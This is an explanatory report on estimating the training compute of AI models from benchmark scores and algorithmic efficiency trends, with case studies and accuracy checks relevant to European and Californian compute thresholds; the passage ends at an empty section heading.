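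The highest possible score on a benchmark isn't always 100%, so a benchmark may be closer to saturation than its scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports an error rate of 43% in the first three tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI rescales the scores to account for the faulty problems. If a perfect model could score only 57%, a model that scored 50% would have 88% of the available points. Epoch AI makes a similar correction for guessing. On a test with four options per question, random answers would score 25%, so a score of 40% becomes 20% on the corrected scale.

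### Combining benchmarks into one index

Analysts can partly get around saturation by putting easy and hard benchmarks on a common scale. If one model has results on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another has results on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark links the two models. With enough such links, analysts can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

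The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method originally developed for comparing students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the approach, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It relies on this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, s. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Software estimates these values together, choosing the set that best matches the observed scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

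Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing similarly capable models, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capability.

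On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI announced a revised index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that one reason for the change was to produce better-justified uncertainty estimates. The method in the 2025 paper searched for a single best-fitting set of values. The revised method calculates a range of plausible values for each model and reports their average, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. By December 2026, the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

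To address saturation, Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only if at least four of its benchmark results are between 10% and 90% after rescaling. Its other results still count, but Epoch AI lowers any above 99.9% to 99.9%, because the formula can't produce a perfect score. Two weeks after the revision, Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of limit affects ECI scores. This is because, under the formula, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model would need to be about 22 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty for an expected score of 99%, and about 33 points above it for 99.9%.

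The index still depends on tests that are hard for current models. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the ECI to estimate how much one result reveals. A score of 50% on the private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier would imply an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would imply 176, give or take 4. The post notes that its model assumes equal noise at every score, but scores vary less near the extremes, so the 4-point margin is probably too wide.

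An index also depends less on any one developer's strengths than a single benchmark does. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. A compute estimate based on only one of those tests could be very different from an estimate based on the other. The index averages over such differences, though Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may still score low despite being very capable in their own field.

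### From an index score to compute

The ECI calculation uses no information about training compute, so an analyst needs a second formula to convert capability into FLOP. Ho and colleagues use this one:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

C is training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. k was estimated for three generations of Meta's Llama models by comparing models of different sizes within each generation, because they shared methods and data. The estimates were 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168.

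The value of k greatly affects the compute estimate when two models differ widely in capability. Suppose the unknown model is 0.5 units more capable than the reference model on the paper's scale, with the same b. Using the average k, its estimated training compute is about 20 times the reference model's. The estimate is 12 times with the Llama 2 k and about 65 times with the Llama 3.1 k. For a gap of 0.1 units, all three estimates are between 1.6 and 2.3 times. An analyst should therefore choose a reference model of similar capability if one is available.

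These figures also give a rough conversion from the published index to compute. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are 20 ECI points apart, differed by about 0.7 to 0.8 units in the paper, depending on the version of Sonnet. At the average k, a tenfold increase in compute therefore corresponded to roughly 10 ECI points. Before the November revision, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 147, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. That interval spans only about a factor of two in compute, so uncertainty about capability isn't the main problem in estimating compute.

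The larger problem is that b changes as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 24 points above GPT-5. If training methods had not changed, the rough conversion would imply that Fable 5.2 took about 250 times as much training compute as GPT-5. An analyst who ignored this improvement could be wrong by a very large factor.

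Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make the conversion harder still. The ECI uses each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort, so a model can score higher by using more inference compute, with no increase in training compute. Since September 2024, when the first of these models appeared, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among models that don't reason this way. Using a reference set of non-reasoning models would probably greatly overestimate a reasoning model's training compute.

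Sources also disagree about whether a point means the same thing across the scale. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive at any level. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the statistical model's assumptions, much as it does with IQ scores. The practical concern for compute estimates is whether the same gain in ECI always requires the same multiple of compute. Ho and colleagues assumed that it does among models that share the same methods, but didn't have enough data to test this in detail.

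### How much confidence to place in an estimate

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence grades, each representing a 90% interval. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. A single grade covers training compute, parameters and dataset size and reflects the least certain of the three, so the compute figure may be more reliable than its grade suggests.

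The table applies the three grades to an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The probabilities assume the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Grade | 90% interval (FLOP) | Chance of being above 10^25 | Chance of being above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 | 95% | 4% |
| Likely | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 | 78% | 19% |
| Speculative | 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 | 70% | 28% |

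The estimate is three times the European threshold, but its grade is Speculative, so there is still a 30% chance that the model is below the threshold. Anyone who quotes a figure from the database without its grade leaves out most of the estimate's information about a model's legal position.

Epoch AI grades an estimate according to which parts are uncertain and by how much. It rates its figure for GPT-4 as Speculative because it had to roughly estimate the training time and hardware from secondhand reports. An estimate from benchmarks depends on how similar the unknown model's training methods were to those of the reference models, which is often hard to judge from outside.

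### Why these estimates can't be used to study performance

Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude compute estimates based on benchmarks from any study of how compute affects benchmark performance, because including them would make the study circular. Suppose a researcher has 20 models with known compute and adds 20 whose compute an analyst estimated from a curve fitted to the first 20. The added models will be close to the curve because the analyst used it to choose their compute figures. They will make the relationship look much stronger than it is while providing no new evidence about it.

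Studies of algorithmic efficiency would have a similar problem. An analyst who infers a new model's compute from its performance assumes that it was about as efficient as the reference models. If researchers then use the estimate to measure whether new models are more efficient, they will tend to find no improvement, even if methods have improved a great deal. Epoch AI records in its database how it estimated each compute figure, so researchers can filter out the figures inferred from performance.

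### What the method does well

Inferring compute from performance doesn't require the developer's cooperation. Analysts can test any model they can send questions to, even one from a country where their own government has no power to demand documents. Other researchers can repeat the tests and update the estimate when better reference models become available.

Estimators also don't have to rely on the developer's own test results. Developers may publish only their most flattering scores, so Epoch AI also runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, and it includes these results whether they are good or bad.

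The method also doesn't require complete records from the developer. Training on a second cluster that the developer left out of its logs would still have improved the model's scores. A surprisingly high score could therefore give an inspector a reason to look for missing records, although better training methods could produce the same score.

The main practical requirement is access to the model. Outsiders can't test a model that is still in training or that the developer uses only internally.

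## Why can equally capable models have used very different amounts of compute?

A model's performance depends on both its training compute and the developer's algorithmic efficiency. Barnett (2025) treats more compute and better algorithms as alternative ways to raise a model's capabilities. Test scores reflect only their combined effect, so even an analyst who has tested a model thoroughly doesn't know how much compute went into it.

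Researchers call that combined effect effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to a reference method

Suppose the reference method needs 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain score. A method five times as efficient needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and one 100 times as efficient needs 10^24 FLOP. The three resulting models have the same score and an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, but the first is at California's threshold, the second is between the Californian and European thresholds, and the third is far below both. An analyst can't work out a model's training compute from its score without also knowing how efficient the developer's method was.

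In the formula capability = k × ln(C) + b, the quality of the training methods, b, is also unknown. If two equally capable models have values of b that differ by Δb, their compute differs by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With the average k of 0.168, a difference of 0.1 in b changes the compute by a factor of 1.8, and 0.3 changes it by a factor of 6. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.88 units higher than GPT-4o on the same scale.

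Software that increases utilisation by keeping the chips busier makes a training run faster and cheaper, but the run still takes the same number of operations.

### Better pretraining

Some developers get more from pretraining because they use a better architecture, or network design. Around 2017 and 2018, language-model developers switched from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which compares all the tokens in a passage with each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that relies largely on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, describes the difference between the two architectures as huge.

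Developers have also improved the optimiser, the rule that turns the measured errors into changes to the parameters. By one estimate, Muon, which the Chinese developer Moonshot adapted for its Kimi K2 model, is roughly twice as efficient as the older AdamW. Choosing a better ratio of tokens to parameters also helps. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that this change, the Chinchilla correction, cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

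Better data can matter as much, although its effect is hard to isolate. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on the common-sense test HellaSwag while using about a tenth of the compute. None of them used distillation or synthetic data. Gopher's training text included about 20 times as much material from books, which may explain the gap, but DeepMind may also have had better methods that it didn't publish. An outsider couldn't have learned about either from the scores alone.

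### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Reinforcement learning has produced some of the largest gains in capability relative to the compute used. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, and rewarding it for correct answers then teaches it to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on MATH Level 5, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

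On the GPQA Diamond trend, where each tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points, a gain of 29 points corresponds to about 260 times as much compute. Compute actually increased by a factor of probably less than 1.1. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a similar, better-documented case. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

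Part of o1's gain came from inference compute. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and the use of reasoning tokens arrived within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Inference compute can also raise a score without further training. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of ARC-AGI puzzles under a cost limit, and the same trained model scored 87.5% with 172 times as much inference compute. With the slope that the ECI assigns to ARC-AGI, that difference is worth about 4 ECI points. An analyst who assumes roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute would wrongly attribute the difference to 2.4 times as much training compute.

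Analysts can reduce this error by giving every model the same inference budget, but they can't remove it, because a model trained to reason will usually make better use of that budget. Tools cause a similar problem. Epoch AI found that o3 did much better with access to tools, which again required no additional training compute.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a small model, the student, learns from the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn more from each token than it would in ordinary pretraining, because text shows only which word came next, while the teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

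An analyst who estimated DistilBERT's compute by comparing its performance with that of ordinary models could therefore overestimate it by a factor of about 30. The estimate would be much closer to the combined compute for the teacher and the student. But the Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's training from the student's total, and the teacher may belong to another company.

Developers can also train a model on text that a stronger model wrote. Microsoft did this with phi-4, using GPT-4o to write much of the text. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. How much of this compute an analyst should estimate depends on the legal definition of training compute, and the analyst can't use a test score to separate the compute that counts from the rest.

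### Small models trained on a lot of text

The methods described so far reduce the compute needed for a given score. Developers also make choices that increase it. For example, they may train a small model on far more text than would minimise training compute, because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 34 billion parameters could reach the same loss with about 640 billion tokens and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The small model therefore used 5.5 times the minimum compute needed to reach its loss. An analyst who assumed the compute-minimizing ratio of tokens to parameters would underestimate its compute by that factor, while one who overlooked distillation would overestimate the compute of a distilled model. The two errors could partly cancel for a small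 model that was also distilled, but the analyst would have no reason to expect them to.

### Training aimed at benchmarks

Developers can also choose training tasks that resemble popular benchmarks. The version of o3 that scored well on ARC-AGI was trained on the benchmark's public training set. This is a legitimate use of the set, but a model without that training might have scored lower with the same amount of compute.

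Nobody has a reliable general figure for how much training for particular kinds of task raises benchmark scores, but Epoch AI's WeirdML results give some indirect evidence. When reasoning models appeared, progress sped up on several other measures but not on the second version of WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. If so, benchmarks that developers train for would give a higher compute estimate for a recent model than WeirdML would, and a large gap between the two estimates could mean that targeted training had raised the higher one.

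### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was clearly the stronger model, scoring 2.65 to GPT-4.5's 2.09 in the 2025 paper behind the ECI. With the average k, that gap of 0.56 implies that GPT-5 took 28 times as much training compute. With the lowest and highest values of k from the Llama models, the estimate ranges from 16 to about 106 times.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute. Neither model's training compute is public, so this is also an outside judgement, but it draws on what was known about OpenAI's methods and circumstances as well as on performance.

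This is because OpenAI focused on post-training, the stages after pretraining. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. New reasoning techniques then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, the new techniques let a developer match a model that takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

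OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, though the result would presumably have been better still. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. Large models are slower and more expensive to experiment on, good training tasks take time to build, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at programming. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released that model.

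Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably still used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included, because the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The Commission doesn't count exploratory experiments, so a developer can use them to find methods that reduce its counted compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this link in its forecasts by assuming that investment in compute also produces better algorithms.

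### GPT-4o and o3

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is more informative because OpenAI's chief scientist released pretraining loss figures for the company's models in November 2026 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He attributes much of the difference in scores to reinforcement learning.

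A gap of 22 ECI points would ordinarily imply about 160 times as much training compute. The scores in the 2025 paper, 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.51 for o3, imply about 80 times as much.

The real increase was probably far smaller. OpenAI wrote that it had increased the training compute for o3's reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude. If o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, ten times as much would still be less than the pretraining compute. If o3 also started from GPT-4o or a similar base model, its total would be less than about twice GPT-4o's. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which base model it used, and AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* offers only a best guess about how the company's models are related, though the similar losses are consistent with a shared or comparable base. On these assumptions, an estimate from the capability scores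 would be at least 40 times too high.

An analyst using pretraining loss would have avoided this error. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. With both the loss and the benchmark scores, the analyst could see that o3's advantage arose after pretraining.

OpenAI's chart also fits Epoch AI's account of GPT-5. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore seems to have come after pretraining. The post also warns that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how the models split text into tokens.

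Even an exact loss figure doesn't separate compute from efficiency within pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs, better methods or both could have caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that the default explanation should be that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at the same time as a large increase in compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the loss plotted against training FLOP. That chart would settle much of the question, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

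### How fast does algorithmic efficiency improve?

If efficiency improved at a known, steady rate, an analyst could correct for it using the models' release dates. But researchers have published estimates of the rate of about 3, 6 and 60 times a year, and these measure somewhat different things.

The estimate of about 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected loss figures for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. They modified the Chinchilla formula so that the value of each parameter and each token grew by a constant percentage every year, then found the percentages that best fitted the data. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The study covered only pretraining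 and ended before reasoning models existed, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate of about 6 times a year is based on benchmark scores, so it includes gains from post-training. They used the average k from the Llama models, 0.168, to calculate b for every model with known compute, then measured how quickly b rose among the most capable models. It rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

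Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Estimating it from the first Llama generation alone gives about 5 times a year, while Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. When the researchers tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9. They excluded models they knew to be distilled.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It concerns how quickly developers can catch up with a capability that already exists. MIRI sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it tracked the least compute any developer had needed to reach that level, and fitted a line to the decline. The weighted average across the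 levels was a nearly 60-fold reduction per year, while the median was 16-fold.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate how the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 40 in a year.

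Critics of the figure of 60 mostly accept that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by more than a factor of 3 a year. Their main objection is that the method is unstable, since the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. One reason is that the first model to reach a level may have been unusually inefficient. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in the data to reach one level, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute, by outside estimates. Training methods didn't improve that much in a week. Removing Grok-3 and another suspected outlier, Llama 3.1 405B, lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16.

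The method also selects the model with the lowest compute estimate at each level, so it is especially sensitive to estimates that are too low. Newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks in the index, and reasoning models score higher partly because they use inference compute, which the analysis doesn't count. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method in an appendix and got results from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. They considered the method unreliable.

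MIRI's final estimate is that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of about 20 a year, rather than 60, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One critic's forecast for the following year implied a factor of about 13. MIRI also disagrees with Ho and colleagues about whether to include distilled models. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how much training methods have improved, but including them makes more sense for estimating the compute of a model whose developer could have trained it on a stronger model's outputs.

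### Does the gain depend on scale?

All three estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but there is good reason to doubt this. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows as models get larger, and the Chinchilla correction may have gone undiscovered for years partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large.

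Suppose, for example, that a new method halves the compute needed at 10^22 FLOP, and that this twofold efficiency gain doubles with every hundredfold increase in scale. At 10^26 FLOP, the method would be eight times as efficient as the old one. An analyst who applied the twofold gain measured on small models to a model of that size would overestimate its compute by a factor of four.

The evidence doesn't settle how common such methods are. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested versions of their formula in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and these predicted the data almost as well as the version they chose. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues leaves open whether efficiency improves faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21.

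Gundlach and colleagues measured individual improvements directly, by training models with and without them. Critics object that they tested only six improvements, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of others. The researchers reply that they set out to explain progress between 2012 and 2023, before most of those methods came into use. We can therefore learn little from their results about the models that regulators are interested in now. Only a few companies can afford the training runs needed to test the newer methods at full scale.

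### What this does to an estimate

Suppose a developer releases a model that is exactly as capable as an older model known to have taken 10^26 FLOP to train. The table shows how much compute the new model would have taken at each rate of progress, depending on how much later it came out.

| Gain in efficiency | Three months later | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 7.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
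| 6 times a year | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60 times a year | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

After one year, the model is above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the lower two rates and well below it at the highest. Any gain of more than 10 times a year puts the model below the threshold. The critic's rate of 13 would therefore also put it below, at about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so rejecting the figure of 60 is not enough to show that the European duties apply.

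The appropriate rate depends on the developer's situation. One of the higher rates may suit a company that is catching up and can train on the outputs of stronger models. But the figure of 60 describes the most efficient model at each level, so it suggests roughly the least compute that a follower might have needed. A typical follower would have used more.

None of the rates gives an upper limit on the compute used. A developer with outdated methods, or one that trained a small model on an enormous amount of text, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP to match a year-old model. The table assumes that the developer kept up with the field, and the test scores don't show whether it did.

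### Comparing with recent, similar models

Analysts who use this method can reduce the error by choosing a more recent reference model. If it came out three months before the new model, rather than a year, the three rates give estimates between 3.6 × 10^25 and 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The highest is about twice the lowest, and all three are between the European and Californian thresholds. Choosing a reference model of the same type reduces the error further. For a reasoning model, that means another reasoning model with a similar inference budget, and preferably one of about the same size.

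Estimating a model's training compute from its performance works best when methods spread quickly between companies and nobody has recently changed how they train. Most of the disagreement about the rate of progress then no longer matters, because progress has had little time to accumulate.

Estimating a model's training compute by comparing it with an earlier model from the same developer fails when the developer has changed its methods in between. Using GPT-4.5 as the reference model for GPT-5 would have given an estimate at least 16 times too high, even though the two came from the same company about six months apart. An analyst who knew that GPT-5 was a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 wasn't could have rejected the comparison, but would have had no such warning of a less visible change, such as a better way of building training tasks.

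Models released at the same time can also differ in compute efficiency if their developers adopted the same method at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the ECI trend by developer and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, two models released in the same month of 2025 could have come from companies about a year apart in their use of the method.

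Training compute is even harder to estimate for distilled models, because developers often don't disclose that they used distillation. Two small models with the same release date, size and scores could have taken very different amounts of compute to train if only one of them was distilled from a strong teacher model.

Finally, the compute figure for a recent reference model is often itself an estimate. Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Even this statement gives only an upper limit for a group of models, not a figure for any one of them. An analyst who uses another estimate as the reference carries over its error. If the reference figure could be wrong by a factor of three, the new estimate can't be more precise than that, however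 similar the two models are.

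## How accurate have outside estimates turned out to be?

Analysts can check an outside estimate only if the developer later publishes the true figure or enough detail to calculate it. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It graded nine of those estimates as high-precision, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It thought another 22 models fell below that threshold but wasn't confident enough to rule them out. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from tests on models from developers that disclose more, and from a few partial disclosures.

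### Tests on models with published details

Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models with known compute. It left each model out of the reference set in turn and took the median of the estimates from the different benchmarks. In a harder version of the test, it left out all three Llama 3 models together.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
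| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

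Across all its data, Epoch AI's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that uses only test scores, but too inaccurate for applying a legal threshold. For example, Qwen2.5-72B and the middle Llama model were both trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but the method estimated more than that for each. The estimates also depended on the choice of reference models. The estimate for Llama 3 405B rose from 2.6 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP when Epoch AI also excluded the two smaller models in the same family.

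The method is probably less accurate in real use than in the test, where the models came from roughly the same period and the curves didn't have to account for several years of better training methods. For that reason, Epoch AI declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models it was estimating. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1.

Forecasts made before the developer publishes anything are a stricter test, but few exist. In June 2024, before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a chart that put the model's training compute at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta later reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the forecast was about 1.3 times the reported figure.

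### Gemini Ultra

Google has never published the training compute of Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, but it disclosed that it had used a large fleet of TPUv4s, its own AI chips, in several data centers. SemiAnalysis's reporting suggested 14 groups of 4,096 chips, or about 57,000 in total, while The Information reported that Google had amassed 77,000 for Gemini. A TPUv4 has a peak speed of 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the smaller fleet could perform 1.6 × 10^25 operations in a month and the larger one 2.2 × 10^25.

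Nobody outside Google knew how many months the training had taken. Epoch AI's notes gave a range of three to six months, but the code that produced its estimate used one to six. The central hardware estimate was 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but would have been 10^26 with the range in the notes. Epoch AI combined its hardware estimate with one from benchmark scores and now lists 5 × 10^25. In February 2024, a forecasting site quoted Epoch AI's figure as 9 × 10^25.

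Other estimates fell in between. SemiAnalysis put the model at 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which for 57,000 chips implies a little over four months of training. A forum commenter noted that 77,000 chips would have performed about 9 × 10^25 operations in that time, and gave a best guess of 8 × 10^25. The commenter also thought that Epoch AI had assumed too high a utilisation, at 40 to 60%, which would have inflated its hardware estimate.

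The highest of these figures is only twice the lowest, but the true error could be larger because the analysts all relied on the same few news reports. If those reports overstated how many chips Google used for Gemini Ultra, every hardware estimate would be too high. All of the figures are above the European threshold, and only the highest reaches California's.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. After a commentator published an article about it, Anthropic told the commentator that the model would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

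The cost gives a rough idea of how far off the estimate of 10^26 FLOP was. At Heim and Koessler's assumed price of about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, a budget of $20 million to $50 million would buy between 2.9 × 10^25 and 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Their price was optimistic, so the money may have bought less. From Anthropic's statement about the cost, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25, which would make 10^26 about three times too high. Because Epoch AI based its figure on Anthropic's statement, the agreement between the two doesn't show that Epoch AI's methods work.

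Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a slightly better test because Epoch AI estimated its compute from benchmark scores, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That much compute would cost about $25 million at Heim and Koessler's price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train", which is consistent with the estimate but would also be consistent with one twice as high. Amodei also said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in the training, which rules out distillation from a bigger model, a common reason for overestimates.

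A partial disclosure is less useful if it depends on another unpublished figure. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates that figure at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI listed 10^25 instead, because Inflection had reported that amount for its previous, weaker model. That reasoning is doubtful, since Inflection may have improved its methods. The choice between the two figures determines whether the model reaches the European threshold.

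### The Claude models of 2026

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, disclosed more about training compute than any leading American developer had for some time. They said that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, counting post-training, and that many took considerably less. McCandlish said that people outside the company tended to overestimate these totals.

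The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) adds that McCandlish expected the disclosure to put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage but thought the issue too important to keep secret. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Kaplan thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

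### An estimate from hardware and prices

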